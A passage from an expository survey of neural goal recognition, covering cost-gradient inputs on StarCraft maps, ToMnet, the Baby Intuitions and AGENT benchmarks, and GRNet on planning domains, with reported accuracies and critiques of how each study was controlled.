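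The most important control uses random frozen layers. In the image test where random features reached 43.2%, features from Raghu and colleagues' best training methods reached about 62%, and guessing would give 20%. Yosinski and colleagues got much worse results from random layers, with accuracy near chance once they froze three or more. Random filters may do better on map pictures, which are simpler than photographs, but this needs testing. If four random frozen layers did as well after five shots as four copied ones, training those layers on 16,000 examples would have had no benefit. The later layers should start from random weights in both cases to keep the comparison fair.

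### Where the labelled paths come from

Nobody had to label the paths in the transfer study, because a program generated each one with a known goal. Real people's paths are easy to label when the goal is a place and a camera can see them arrive. Duhamel and colleagues labelled pedestrians in a street video by where each person was last seen. After a building changes, its operator can likewise wait for visitors to finish their walks, label each walk by where it ended, and then retrain the recogniser.

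The time needed to collect examples of every goal depends on the least popular one. If one visitor in a hundred goes there, collecting five examples takes 500 visitors on average. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza mention bomb attacks as a case where nobody can gather enough data to train a network from scratch, but five examples on the new map may also be impossible to collect. Labels are also unreliable when people give up on the way or hide where they are going. If the layout changes every few days, the labelled paths may be out of date before there are enough of them.

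Many updates change less than those in the study, which replaced the map, start and goals at once. When a single corridor closes, for example, each goal keeps its number and most routes stay the same. Retraining might then take fewer examples if they include the affected routes, but the study did not test this.

Later recognisers need less retraining but still need examples. *GRAML* handles new goals without retraining by comparing the observed behaviour with example sequences for each goal, which an expert supplies or the system generates. *GRAIL* (2026), which trains a separate policy for each goal by imitation, leaves few-shot transfer to new goals for future work and does not study entirely new environments.

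An operator with an up-to-date map could also use a planner to generate the labelled paths. But a network trained on them would learn patterns in the planner's routes rather than the visitors', and the cost formula can use the same map without training.

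## Giving the network path costs for the new map

A planner can generate training paths for a network, but it can also help more directly by supplying path costs as input. Duhamel and colleagues (2020) used a search program to compute these costs on each map, so a new map needs a new search but no further training. They call the approach imagination-augmented deep learning, after game-playing programs that simulate possible futures before choosing a move.

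### Two measures of progress

Their first kind of input, gradients of costs, measures how much closer each step brings the agent to each goal:

cost gradient = cost from the previous position to the goal − cost from the current position to the goal

The costs are those of the cheapest walkable route, so computing them requires the map. The second kind, sequential deviations, uses straight-line distances instead:

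sequential deviation = distance from the previous position to the goal − distance from the current position to the goal

For these, the positions of the agent and the goals are enough.

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid. Goal B is four cells to the north. Goal A is four cells to the east, but a wall fills the three lowest cells of the column halfway between the start and A. The agent is heading for A, so it walks three cells north and then east through the gap above the wall.

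| Step | Cost gradient for A | Cost gradient for B | Sequential deviation for A | Sequential deviation for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, north | +1 | +1 | −0.12 | +1 |
| 2, north | +1 | +1 | −0.35 | +1 |
| 3, north | +1 | +1 | −0.53 | +1 |
| 4, east | +1 | −1 | +0.76 | −0.41 |
| 5, east | +1 | −1 | +0.64 | −0.82 |

The remaining cost to A falls steadily from 10 to 5, but the straight-line distance to A first rises from 4 to 5 because the agent has to walk away from A to get around the wall. After five steps, the agent is 1.76 cells closer to B in a straight line and only 0.39 cells closer to A, so the total still points to the wrong goal. Without the wall, the first three cost gradients for A would be −1, but the sequential deviations would be the same.

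The cost gradients for a goal sum to the cost from the start minus the cost from the current position. This is the difference in Masters and Sardina's formula with the sign reversed, so a network that only summed the gradients would rank the goals as the formula does. Any advantage over the formula has to come from the order of the steps, which is lost in the total, or from the network's other inputs.

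Maynard (2019), in *La reconnaissance d’intention par apprentissage profond à l’aide de connaissances symboliques*, a master's thesis with an earlier version of the method, gives an example where the order matters. An agent on a small grid with four goals walks away from goal 1 and then loops back to it. The network had trained on other maps. These are the probabilities that it and the cost formula gave to goal 1:

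| Step | Network with cost gradients | Cost formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 19% | 1% |
| 8 | 69% | 6% |
| 9 | 95% | 33% |
| 10 | 99% | 79% |

At step 6, goal 1 was six points behind the two leading goals in the formula's count. Each step of the return took the agent one cell closer to goal 1 and one cell further from the other two, which closed the gap by two points. The goals were therefore tied after three steps, and the formula ranked goal 1 first after the fourth. The network gave more weight to the recent steps and ranked goal 1 first at step 8.

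This is a single path that the researchers drew by hand. The network's predictions were also less sensible at the beginning. For the first four steps, the other three goals had exactly equal costs, yet the network gave one of them nearly half the probability, and the agent turned away from that goal at step 5. The costs cannot explain the higher probability, which may come from a tendency of the program that generated the training paths.

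### Why these inputs carry over to another map

A coordinate such as "column 12, row 40" can be next to a goal on one map and inside a wall on another, but a cost gradient of +1 means one step closer to the goal on any map. The range of values does not depend on the map either. When all moves cost the same and the agent moves only up, down, left or right, each step changes the remaining cost by exactly one. Sequential deviations always lie between −1 and 1. A network can therefore learn a rule such as "prefer the goal whose recent values are mostly positive" on some maps and apply it on others.

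On the StarCraft maps, the search computed a cost gradient for every cell, and the network received these gradients as an extra image at each step. This probably also helped with the limited window that held back the earlier all-maps network, because the gradient for a goal is stored in the goal's own cell, where a single 3-by-3 filter can combine it with the goal's marker.

Each goal now has its own channel. The picture has five channels for the goals and one each for obstacles, walkable cells, the agent's position and the cost gradients. Separate goal channels remove the numbering problem of the transfer study, because renumbering the goals now changes the input together with the correct answer. The network for sequential deviations avoids the same problem by taking a separate sequence of numbers for each goal. Both networks are still limited to five goals.

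### Results by map size

Duhamel and colleagues used 30 StarCraft maps, shrank them to three sizes and placed five random goals on each. As in the group's earlier work, A* generated the paths with some random errors. The test set had 3,000 paths. The paper shows the accuracies as curves without printed numbers and describes them in words:

| Map size | Cost gradients | Sequential deviations |
|---|---|---|
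| 16 by 16 | more accurate than the cost formula | lower accuracy |
| 64 by 64 | did not scale well | more accurate than the other methods |
| 128 by 128 | too large to train with the available computers | more accurate than the cost formula |

The trouble on larger maps seems to come from the pictures rather than the cost gradients. At 64 by 64, the network received nine pictures of 4,096 cells each, or 36,864 numbers, for every step of the path. The smaller network, which used sequential deviations, received five numbers per step. The two networks also had different designs, so the table compares networks as much as inputs. The small network could instead take five cost gradients per step, one for each goal, which would require only five searches per map. The researchers did this for their pedestrian data but report no such test on the StarCraft maps. Maynard acknowledges that the costs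 at the goals would have been enough, and explains that the full picture was meant to help the network generalise to new goal positions.

Sequential deviations contain no information about walls, so it is surprising that they did best on the largest maps. Duhamel and colleagues suggest that longer paths reveal more about the agent's general direction. Generating the paths with A* may also have helped. For a goal 10 cells east and 50 cells north on open ground, a step east and a step north both have a cost gradient of +1, but their sequential deviations are about 0.2 and 1. Straight-line distances contain information about the shape of the route that exact costs leave out. A network could use this information to learn which routes A* tends to produce, and that knowledge would carry over to the test maps. The lead of sequential deviations over the cost formula might shrink if the paths came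 from another program or from people.

### How new were the maps, and how much did the costs help?

The researchers tested on new configurations but do not report how many maps they held out or the accuracy on each one. If they held out a fifth of the 30 maps, the 3,000 test paths came from only six layouts, and one or two unusually open maps could noticeably shift the average accuracy.

The version of the paper in Duhamel's thesis also plots results for a plain LSTM at all three map sizes. On the pedestrian data, this network received only the coordinates of the path. If the same was true on the StarCraft maps, its input did not include the goal locations, and it could do no better than chance on a new map with random goals. A fair control would receive the walls, goals and path, and lack only the costs.

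Maynard ran such a control on 28 StarCraft maps. One version of the network received only the eight channels that show the map, the agent and the goals. A second also received the remaining cost to every cell, and a third received the cost gradients instead of the costs. At 8 by 8 cells, all three easily beat the cost formula, probably because the filters covered the whole map and the paths averaged fewer than eight steps. At 16 by 16, the version without costs fell behind while the other two still beat the formula. At 32 by 32 and 48 by 48, only the version with cost gradients did as well as the formula, and its small lead was not significant. Raw costs vary much more on large maps, which Maynard thinks made training harder.

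This is better evidence that the costs themselves help. However, the thesis mentions no held-out maps, so the control shows that costs let one network work on 28 maps, with new starts and goals each time, but not how much they help on a map missing from the training data.

### Wrong costs

An operator's map may be out of date, so it matters how well a recogniser works with incorrect costs. On the 16-by-16 maps, Duhamel and colleagues added a random amount between 0 and 10 to the cost of about one move in five, and then to the cost of every move. They used these wrong costs in both the cost formula and the cost gradients. The errors affected the network less than the formula. Sequential deviations were unaffected because they do not use costs.

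The comparison favours the network because it still received a correct picture of the walls, while the formula had only the wrong costs. The researchers also do not say whether the network had trained with wrong costs. If it had, it could have learned how far to trust them. When an operator's map has just become outdated, the network has been trained on correct costs, so nothing in its training would have taught it this.

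Random errors are also spread across the map, whereas closing a corridor makes the old costs badly wrong only for routes that went through it. Testing the effect of outdated costs would mean computing the costs on the old map, generating the paths on the new one, and scoring the affected paths separately.

### Pedestrians on one street

The researchers also used 489 paths of real pedestrians, taken from video of a street near a shop, with 391 for training and 98 for testing. The five goals were the shop and four places where people left the frame. With either kind of input, the network was more accurate than the cost formula and the plain LSTM.

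The plain LSTM is a reasonable control here because the goals never move, so a network can learn their positions from the training paths. The costs and distances still helped, perhaps because 391 paths are few for learning both the goals' positions and people's habits. The cost formula was at a disadvantage because the pedestrians often strayed from the shortest route and because the map, which the researchers extracted from the video, may have contained errors.

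All the paths come from the same street, so this was a test of new paths on a training map. It was also small, with only 98 test paths, so the accuracy of around 75% has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points. The result supports the claim that a network can adapt to how people really walk, but the test didn't cover new layouts.

### Who works out the new map?

In every test with cost gradients, the search had already found the routes on the map before the network produced an answer. The network learned to use route costs, not to derive them from a picture of walls. An operator needs the same up-to-date map as for the cost formula, plus training paths, but the network can learn the agent's habits and how much weight to give older steps. Maynard says the drawback of the method is that it still needs a model of the environment.

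Later systems combine planning and learning in other ways. Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Slow Goal Recognition*, built a recogniser with one process based on machine learning and another based on classical planning. Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning*, used planning knowledge to design the training data. In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that expresses a demonstrator's intent as a short program and uses a robot planner to check whether the program fits the demonstration.

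In *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) recognise goals on StarCraft maps without a trained network. They use a planner to generate several paths to each goal in advance, then compare the observed path with them. For the comparison, they convert each path into a path signature, a fixed-length list of numbers that describes its shape. Some of the numbers give the total movement in each direction, and others depend on the order of the movements. For example, one number is 1 for a path that goes one unit east and then one unit north, but 0 for a path that goes north and then east. The method therefore keeps information about the route that the cost formula discards.

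Tesch and colleagues chose their settings on 10 StarCraft scenarios and tested on 18 others. The best version, which also aligns paths walked at different speeds, had a precision of 53.6%, compared with 47.9% for the best earlier method tested. Its accuracy was 86.7%, but this appears to include credit for every wrong goal that the recogniser rejects. The planner ran seven times per problem, which suggests seven goals. A recogniser that names one goal out of seven and is right 53.6% of the time would score 86.7% by that count, so the precision is the better figure to compare with accuracies elsewhere. Preparing a scenario took about five minutes. After that, the best version needed about 20 seconds for each observed path, and a slightly less precise version needed 0.03 seconds. Tesch and colleagues note that learned recognisers need existing training data, but they did not test any on these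 maps, so it is unclear whether a network with cost gradients would do better.

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) also offers some new evidence on whether a network can estimate route costs for a changed layout. It studies planning from images in a simulation where a ball moves between two rooms through a doorway. The researchers used one layout of the wall and doorway to train an add-on that corrects a network's internal estimate of the cost of reaching a goal. They then tested it without further training on four other layouts, with four new goals on each. In all 16 cases, the correction improved how well the estimates ranked positions by their true walking distance from the goal.

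A recogniser could use such estimates instead of computing costs by search. But the new layouts still had one wall and one doorway, far simpler than a StarCraft map. The researchers also checked for steps near the doorway that shorten the true route but raise the estimated cost. In a recogniser, each such step would give the cost gradient the wrong sign near the doorway, where the agent's choice of room reveals most about its goal.

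## Networks trained on many mazes, and tests borrowed from infant psychology

Duhamel and colleagues gave their network route costs that a search program had computed on each map. A network might not need them if it trained on enough different layouts to learn for itself how walls shape routes. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network on randomly generated mazes to predict what the agents in them would do. ("Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute desires, beliefs and intentions to others.)

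Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a few walls and four coloured objects, all placed at random. An episode ended when the agent reached one of the objects, so these were the candidate goals.

### What the network receives

The network, called ToMnet, takes three kinds of input:

- The current layout. This is a picture with one channel for the walls, one for each object and one for the agent.
- Past episodes of the same agent in other mazes. One part of the network turns each episode into a short list of numbers, then adds the lists together to form a summary of the agent's character.
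- The current path so far. A second part processes these steps in order and produces a summary the size of the maze.

A third part combines the picture with the two summaries. It outputs a probability for each possible next move, a probability that the agent will end up at each object, and a map of the cells the agent is likely to visit.

This design avoids two problems of the StarCraft networks. Each object has its own channel and its own output, so the blue object has the same number in every maze. The network also averages over the whole grid before it predicts an object, so it lacks the narrow window of the all-maps StarCraft network. But it can only predict the four objects it was trained on.

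### Goals in new mazes

The first goal-seeking agents planned their routes by value iteration. Each agent had a favourite object worth almost 1 point, while the other three were worth almost nothing. Each move carried a penalty of 0.01, so even a 30-step walk lost only 0.3 points, and the favourite was nearly always worth walking to.

ToMnet received one complete past episode and the initial state of a new maze, and predicted the goal before the agent had moved. Rabinowitz and colleagues show examples in which the predictions match what the agents did, but they give no accuracy figures. Even without any past episodes, the network predicted the right object when only one was within reach, so it made some use of the walls.

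The researchers then raised the penalty for each move to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. Two moves now cancelled out the reward for the favourite object, so these agents generally went to the nearest object. ToMnet needed only one past path to distinguish the two groups. When it had seen an agent walk a long way to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would choose orange from anywhere in the new maze. If the agent had instead taken a short walk to a green object, ToMnet mostly predicted whichever object was near. A recogniser that had stored only the second agent's apparent preference for green would have been wrong about that agent as soon as the layout changed.

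In a further experiment, the observed agents were themselves neural networks that had learned by trial and error. Here the researchers measured how much each input helped to predict the final object. They report a loss, which is lower for better predictions and penalises confident mistakes heavily:

| Input | Loss |
|---|---|
| Current layout and position only | 0.36 |
| With the path so far | 0.30 |
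| With past episodes | 0.16 |
| With both | 0.14 |

Most of the improvement came from past episodes, which showed what the agent usually preferred. The path so far added little, partly because these agents had to visit a fixed subgoal before going to their favourite object. Giving the network another agent's character summary raised the loss to 0.78, much worse than giving it no history.

The recognisers in the earlier sections knew nothing about the individual agent and had to work from an unfinished path, so ToMnet's results on new mazes are weaker evidence for that task than they first appear. The results also lack a comparison with a cost-based recogniser, which should do well on agents that plan optimal routes. The test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, and the researchers report no test on larger mazes or on mazes built differently.

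### New agents, and agents that miss a change

Some of the agents that had learned by trial and error were blind, some saw only the 5-by-5 area around them and had no memory, and some had both that view and a memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others of the same three kinds. The 120 test agents came from only 30 distinct networks, because each network appeared four times with the object colours permuted.

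The only test of ToMnet on kinds of agent it hadn't trained on used much simpler agents, which ignored the maze and chose each move with fixed probabilities. Some nearly always made the same move, and others were more random. ToMnet predicted the kind it had trained on better than other kinds. When it trained on a mixture of both, it predicted both well.

One experiment comes close to an environment update. When an agent reached the subgoal, the four objects sometimes immediately changed places. An agent that could not see the change kept heading for where its favourite object had been. ToMnet was given the whole maze, including the new positions, yet it correctly predicted that distant changes would affect the agent's next move less than nearby ones. It did so even when its training included no such changes, presumably because it had learned that these agents respond mainly to what is close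 to them. The predicted effect faded gradually with distance, although the agents' field of view had a sharp edge.

### When two objects swap places

ToMnet's four outputs stand for objects, so it cannot represent an agent that wants to reach a particular corner. On the StarCraft maps, the goals were places. The difference matters when an update moves the goals. For example, if a shop moves to the other end of a building, a recogniser has to predict whether the shop's regular visitors will follow it.

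In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published an experiment on this question with infants aged five and nine months. The infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left and ignore a toy bear on the right. Then the toys swapped places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the left again, now for the bear, than when it reached to the right for the ball. Psychologists interpret longer looking as surprise, so the infants apparently took the goal to be the ball rather than the location.

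*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned this and similar experiments into tests for machines. The agent is a simple shape that moves around a 10-by-10 grid seen from above. In eight short videos, the grid contains two objects that stay in roughly the same places, and the agent goes to the same one each time. Then the objects swap places. In one test video the agent follows its object to the new place, and in the other it goes to the old place and reaches the other object.

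The explanations "it goes to the red object" and "it goes to the upper left" predict the eight videos almost equally well, so by Bayes' rule the videos barely change the odds between the two. Which explanation is more likely therefore depends on prior knowledge, which a network must get from its training.

A single trip after the swap is far more informative. If the agent follows its rule nine times out of ten, one trip shifts the odds by a factor of nine, and a second trip in the same direction raises that factor to 81. An operator whose shop has moved could therefore learn the answer from the first few visitors.

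### Training and scoring

BIB provides 28,000 training episodes of four kinds. Each kind lacks something that the tests require:

| Training task | Episodes | What changes in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent walks to a single object | 10,000 | There are two objects to choose from |
| The agent picks one of two objects right beside it | 10,000 | The objects are further away |
| A new agent takes over partway through, with one object | 4,000 | There are two objects |
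| The agent uses a key to remove a barrier around itself | 4,000 | The barrier is around the object |

The tests score a network on its surprise and don't require it to name a goal. At each step the network predicts the agent's next move or the next video frame, and its largest error in a video counts as its surprise at that video. It gets a pair of videos right if the unexpected one has the higher surprise, so guessing scores 50%.

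Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predict the next move, and Video-RNN predicts the next frame. BC-MLP treats the steps from the eight videos as an unordered collection, while the other two process them in sequence.

Others have since tried different designs. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold) uses a video transformer, a network that can relate any frame of a video to any other. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduces a network called IRENE. Its input is the position, colour and shape of everything on the grid, plus their relative positions, rather than pixels. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) introduces HBToM,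 which uses a planner and probability calculations in place of a trained network.

These are the percentages of pairs that each system got right:

| Test | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swap places | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| A new agent may not share the old one's preference | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
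| The preferred object is out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Agents take efficient routes | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 77.1 | 94.7 | 96.0 |
| Agents use a key only when they need it | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 |

They date from 2021 to 2024 and come from specialised systems, so they are no guide to how a current general-purpose model would do.

### Familiar parts in a new combination

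BC-MLP scored 26.3% on the swap test, well below chance. In almost three quarters of the pairs, its error was larger when the agent went to its usual object. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the network had encoded a preferred place. BC-RNN and Video-RNN scored about 48% because, in about 70% of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. The designers had ensured that the preferred object was not consistently the closer one, so this rule did no better than chance.

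All three networks had done well on new episodes of their training tasks, including the task with two objects. They could predict which object an agent would choose when the objects were beside it, and how it would walk around walls to a single object, but not how it would walk to the one it preferred when two objects were far away. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the longer paths in the test videos may have been hard for the two networks that read steps in sequence.

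ToMnet's training mazes had no such gap. Every maze had several objects at varying distances, with walls in between, so training combined choice and navigation. Some mazes had objects that the agent could not reach, and the network learned to rule them out. Video-RNN, by contrast, often predicted that the agent would go to an object enclosed by walls. Varied training layouts can therefore prepare a network for new layouts from the same generator, but it can still fail a test that combines familiar parts in a way the generator never did.

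The amount of training also differed. ToMnet trained on 32 million examples, while Video-RNN made 11 passes over 22,400 episodes, or about 250,000 in all, although each episode contains many steps to learn from. Adding a few thousand episodes with two distant objects to BIB's training set could separate the two explanations. If scores on the swap test then rose sharply, the missing combination was the main problem.

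Some failures are also not visible in the table's averages. On the key test, Video-RNN scored 99.7% when there was no barrier, but 62.9% when a barrier blocked the object and the agent needed the key. Gandhi and colleagues found that the networks simply predicted a direct walk to the object, which is correct in most of these episodes.

Of the two later networks, the video transformer did much better on the swap test but was at chance when a new agent appeared, while IRENE showed the reverse pattern. Oddly, IRENE could link a preference to a particular agent but couldn't predict that the agent would follow its preferred object to a new place. The eight introductory videos may explain this. In the test with a new agent, the objects' positions vary widely across the videos, which shows that the agent is after an object. In the swap test, the objects stay in the same places throughout the videos,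 so the agent could be after either an object or a place, and IRENE may not have learned which explanation to prefer.

### What infants did on the same test

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed 11-month-old infants the BIB videos over video calls and measured how long they looked. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the old place after the swap, though this effect was only just statistically significant in each of two experiments (p = 0.040 and p = 0.049). The infants also looked longer when an agent that had been taking efficient routes took a needless detour.

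On the other tests, the infants showed no clear sign of the expected surprise, so the benchmark's name does not mean that any baby would score 100%. The researchers think some of these failures happened because the walls had moved between the introductory videos and the test. Infants may have taken the new layout for a different place and not expected the agent to have the same goal there.

The comparison still shows that the networks behaved differently. BC-MLP had the opposite expectation about the swap, and the other two had none. Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' across all the tests, and found distances between 0.30 and 0.49. An imaginary observer equally surprised by both videos in every test would have been closer, at 0.14.

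### A planner with a memory for preferences

HBToM resembles the cost-based recognisers. In Masters and Sardina's formula, somebody has to supply the prior probability of each goal and the constant β, which represents how closely agents follow efficient routes. HBToM estimates both from the agent's past episodes. For example, if it starts out treating every strength of preference between two objects as equally likely, then after eight trips to the red object the probability of red on the next trip is

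(8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9

If walls enclose the red object, the model drops it from the list and gives the other object a probability of 1. The planner then works out the routes on the new layout. The model measures surprise by how far the test video shifts its estimates of the agent's goal and efficiency, and by how unlikely the observed steps were.

This explains why moving a wall affects HBToM so little. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the rules of the grid by hand and gave the model the exact positions of everything on it, while the three original networks had to work from video. HBToM's high score on the swap test also follows largely from the assumption that goals are objects, which meant it could not have concluded that the agent preferred a place. It would be wrong about someone who does prefer a place, such as a commuter who always waits at the same spot on the platform.

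Bortoletto and colleagues left HBToM out of their comparison because it is scored differently. The networks' surprise is their prediction error, whereas HBToM converts its measures of surprise into a rating using small classifiers tuned on artificial episodes similar to the test set. HBToM's lead of more than 50 points over IRENE on the swap test is unlikely to come from the scoring alone, but smaller gaps in the table are less reliable.

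### Holding out types of scene

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, made a similar benchmark with 3D animations, in which agents climb ramps, jump over walls and cross gaps. It has 13 types of scene in four groups: preferences between objects, efficient routes, hidden obstacles, and trade-offs between reward and effort. Shu and colleagues compared a network based on ToMnet with a planning model called BIPaCK, and both received the exact positions of all objects. BIPaCK rebuilds each scene in a physics simulator and looks for the path with the highest value of

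reward of the object reached − effort of getting there

Its surprise is the distance between that path and the one in the video. Chance is again 50%, and a single human observer scored 91%.

| Training | Network | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All types of scene | 90% | 96% |
| One type held out | 65% | 94% |
| A whole group held out | 71% | 94% |

The network scored 90% with every type of scene in training, but its score varied by type. It scored 100% on two types of preference scene where a hard obstacle stood in front of one object, because the agent always went the other way. On the two types without this clue, it scored 57% and 67%.

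The largest drop came on a scene type where the surprising video shows the agent passing through a wall. The network got every pair right when this type was in its training set. When it trained only on the other four types of efficient-route scene, it got 5% right, so it nearly always rated the walk through the wall as less surprising. In those four types, the expected path is usually the more direct one, so a network can do well on them by favouring direct paths and ignoring walls.

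When the researchers held out the whole group of efficient-route scenes from training, the network scored 85% on the same type. Training on closely related scenes had apparently taught it a shortcut that it did not learn from the other groups. More varied training helps a recogniser only if it includes cases where such shortcuts fail. For a maze generator, that means mazes where picking the nearest goal, the straightest path or the usual place often gives the wrong answer.

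Part of the drop from 90% to 65% may simply be due to less training data. For the tests with one type held out, Shu and colleagues trained a separate network for each group of scenes, so each network saw far fewer trials. If the benchmark's 1,920 training trials are divided evenly among the types, a network for a group with only two types had about 150 trials to learn from. A fairer test would compare networks trained on the same number of trials, with and without the held-out type.

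BIPaCK depends much less on training data, which it uses only to adjust quantities such as the effort of a jump. It did worst on scenes with a low wall, scoring between 75% and 85%. Its estimate of that effort was inaccurate, so it predicted that the agent would walk around the wall when the agent jumped over it.

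## GRNet: new problems, new objects and paths from another planner

ToMnet could predict only the four objects it had trained on, and the StarCraft networks that gave each goal its own output could handle only five or ten goals. Many goals are combinations, such as a set of packages that must each reach a certain address, and no network can have an output for every combination. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with GRNet, a network that scores the separate facts that make up a goal. Once trained, GRNet can choose among goals that never appeared in its training data, as long as it has an output for each fact in them.

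### From actions to facts

GRNet works on planning domains, which describe the world as a list of facts, each true or false, and a list of actions that change them. In Blocksworld, for example, a robot hand stacks blocks on a table. "Block C is on block B" is a fact, and "stack C on B" is an action. A goal is a set of facts that the agent wants to make true.

The network receives only the names of the observed actions, in order. An embedding layer, trained with the rest of the network, turns each name into a list of numbers, and an LSTM processes these lists in sequence. An attention mechanism then weights the LSTM's output at each step and combines the outputs into a single summary, so that informative actions can count for more than routine ones. The last layer has one unit for each possible fact, and each unit outputs a number between 0 and 1. The higher the number, the more likely the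 fact is to belong to the agent's goal.

To score a candidate goal, GRNet adds up the outputs for its facts. Chiari and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that picks up block C, stacks it on B, and picks up F. The first candidate goal is F on C and C on B. The second is G on H and H on F. Suppose the outputs are:

| Fact | Candidate goal | Output |
|---|---|---|
| C on B | first | 1.000 |
| F on C | first | 0.017 |
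| H on F | second | 0.003 |
| G on H | second | 0.000 |

The first goal scores 1.017 and the second 0.003, so GRNet chooses the first. Almost all of its score comes from a fact the agent has already made true.

Adding up the outputs favors longer goals. The outputs are never negative, so adding a fact to a candidate goal can't lower its score. If one candidate were "C on B" and another were "C on B and F on C", GRNet would never rank the shorter one first, even if the agent stopped after stacking C. Averaging the outputs instead would favor short goals. Goals in the Blocksworld tests had between 4 and 16 facts, but the paper does not report whether GRNet chose the longer ones too often.

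### New problems in six domains

Chiari and colleagues trained one network for each of six standard domains. In Depots, Driverlog and Logistics, vehicles deliver goods. In Zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers between cities, and in Satellite, satellites make observations and send the data to the ground.

The GRNet study generated random problems for each domain and used the planner LPG to find up to four plans per problem. From each plan it took between 30% and 70% of the actions, in order, and paired them with the plan's goal, which gave 55,000 training examples per domain. The tests used 1,000 new problems per domain, with plans from a different planner, LAMA. This split is stricter than in the StarCraft studies, where an A* program generated both the training and the test paths, so the networks could benefit from patterns particular to its routes.

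They compared GRNet with LGR, a recogniser that uses a model of the domain and needs no training, and with a combination of the two. These are the accuracies when the recognisers received a 30% sample of each plan:

| Domain | Known actions | Known facts | LGR | GRNet | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 968 | 506 | 38.9% | 52.4% | 63.7% |
| Depots | 13,050 | 150 | 47.5% | 59.8% | 71.9% |
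| Driverlog | 4,860 | 156 | 41.3% | 65.4% | 72.7% |
| Logistics | 15,154 | 154 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 77.6% |
| Satellite | 33,225 | 629 | 74.0% | 75.1% | 85.5% |
| Zenotravel | 23,724 | 66 | 49.7% | 76.9% | 85.7% |

Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time in Blocksworld, which has around 20 candidate goals per problem, and 8% to 17% of the time in the other domains. GRNet was also faster, taking 0.06 seconds per problem, compared with 1.16 seconds for LGR.

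The observed actions came from anywhere in the plan and usually included a late one. Zenotravel plans average 22 actions, according to Chiari's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Approaches to Goal Recognition*, which extends the GRNet work. In a 30% sample of a plan that long, the last action is on average step 20.

Serina and colleagues gave GRNet a harder test, showing it each plan from the beginning, one action at a time, and asking for an answer after every action. Averaged over the six domains, GRNet ranked the right goal first after 57.1% of the actions, compared with 52.9% for a planning-based recogniser designed for this setting. On a stricter measure, which counts a right answer only if the recogniser never changes it later, both scored about 51%. Much of GRNet's advantage on scattered samples therefore seems to disappear when it has to commit to a goal early, although the two studies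 compared it with different planning-based recognisers.

### Adding a model-based score

LGR starts from landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. For example, the hand must hold F before F can be put on C. LGR works out which landmarks the agent has already reached and scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that have been reached. Landmarks shared by several candidate goals count for less. In the example with blocks B, C and F, LGR gives the first goal 0.85 and the second 0.28.

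The combination puts both sets of scores on the same scale with the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Then it adds the two results for each goal:

| | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|
| LGR, rescaled | 0.639 | 0.361 |
| GRNet, rescaled | 0.734 | 0.266 |
| Sum | 1.373 | 0.627 |

The formula gives GRNet more influence than LGR, because LGR's scores lie between 0 and 1, while GRNet's can be as high as the number of facts in the goal. Under the softmax formula, if GRNet scores a goal more than one point above all the others, LGR's output cannot change which goal is chosen. One point is roughly one fact that the network predicts with high confidence. LGR therefore affects the choice only when GRNet gives its top goals similar scores, which is probably why the combination did better than either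 recogniser alone in every domain.

GRNet's lead over LGR was smaller on an older, narrower set of test problems, in which all the plans for one set of candidate goals start from the same initial state. With a sample of 30% of the plan, GRNet averaged 64% across the six domains and LGR 56%, compared with 66% and 51% on the new test problems. On the older set, LGR beat GRNet in Satellite with a 70% sample, scoring 93.4% against 84.5%, while the combination scored 88.1%. The 2023 paper presents this as an exception, but the fuller results in Chiari's thesis include others, such as Blocksworld with a 10% sample, where LGR scored 30.1% and GRNet 18.9%.

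The older set has only 84 Satellite problems, so the nine-point gap is seven or eight problems. Chiari and colleagues attribute most of GRNet's errors there to candidate goals that are very similar. This fits the way GRNet scores goals, because any fact that two goals share adds the same amount to both scores. The choice then depends on the few facts that differ, which the network may not have learned well.

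### The 23rd block

All the test problems used objects that the network already covered. The Blocksworld network covers 22 blocks and 968 actions. Picking up and putting down each block account for 44 of the actions, and stacking each block on any of the other 21 or taking it off again accounts for the other 924. The 506 facts are the 462 ways for one block to be on another, plus two facts for each block, that it is on the table and that nothing is on top of it.

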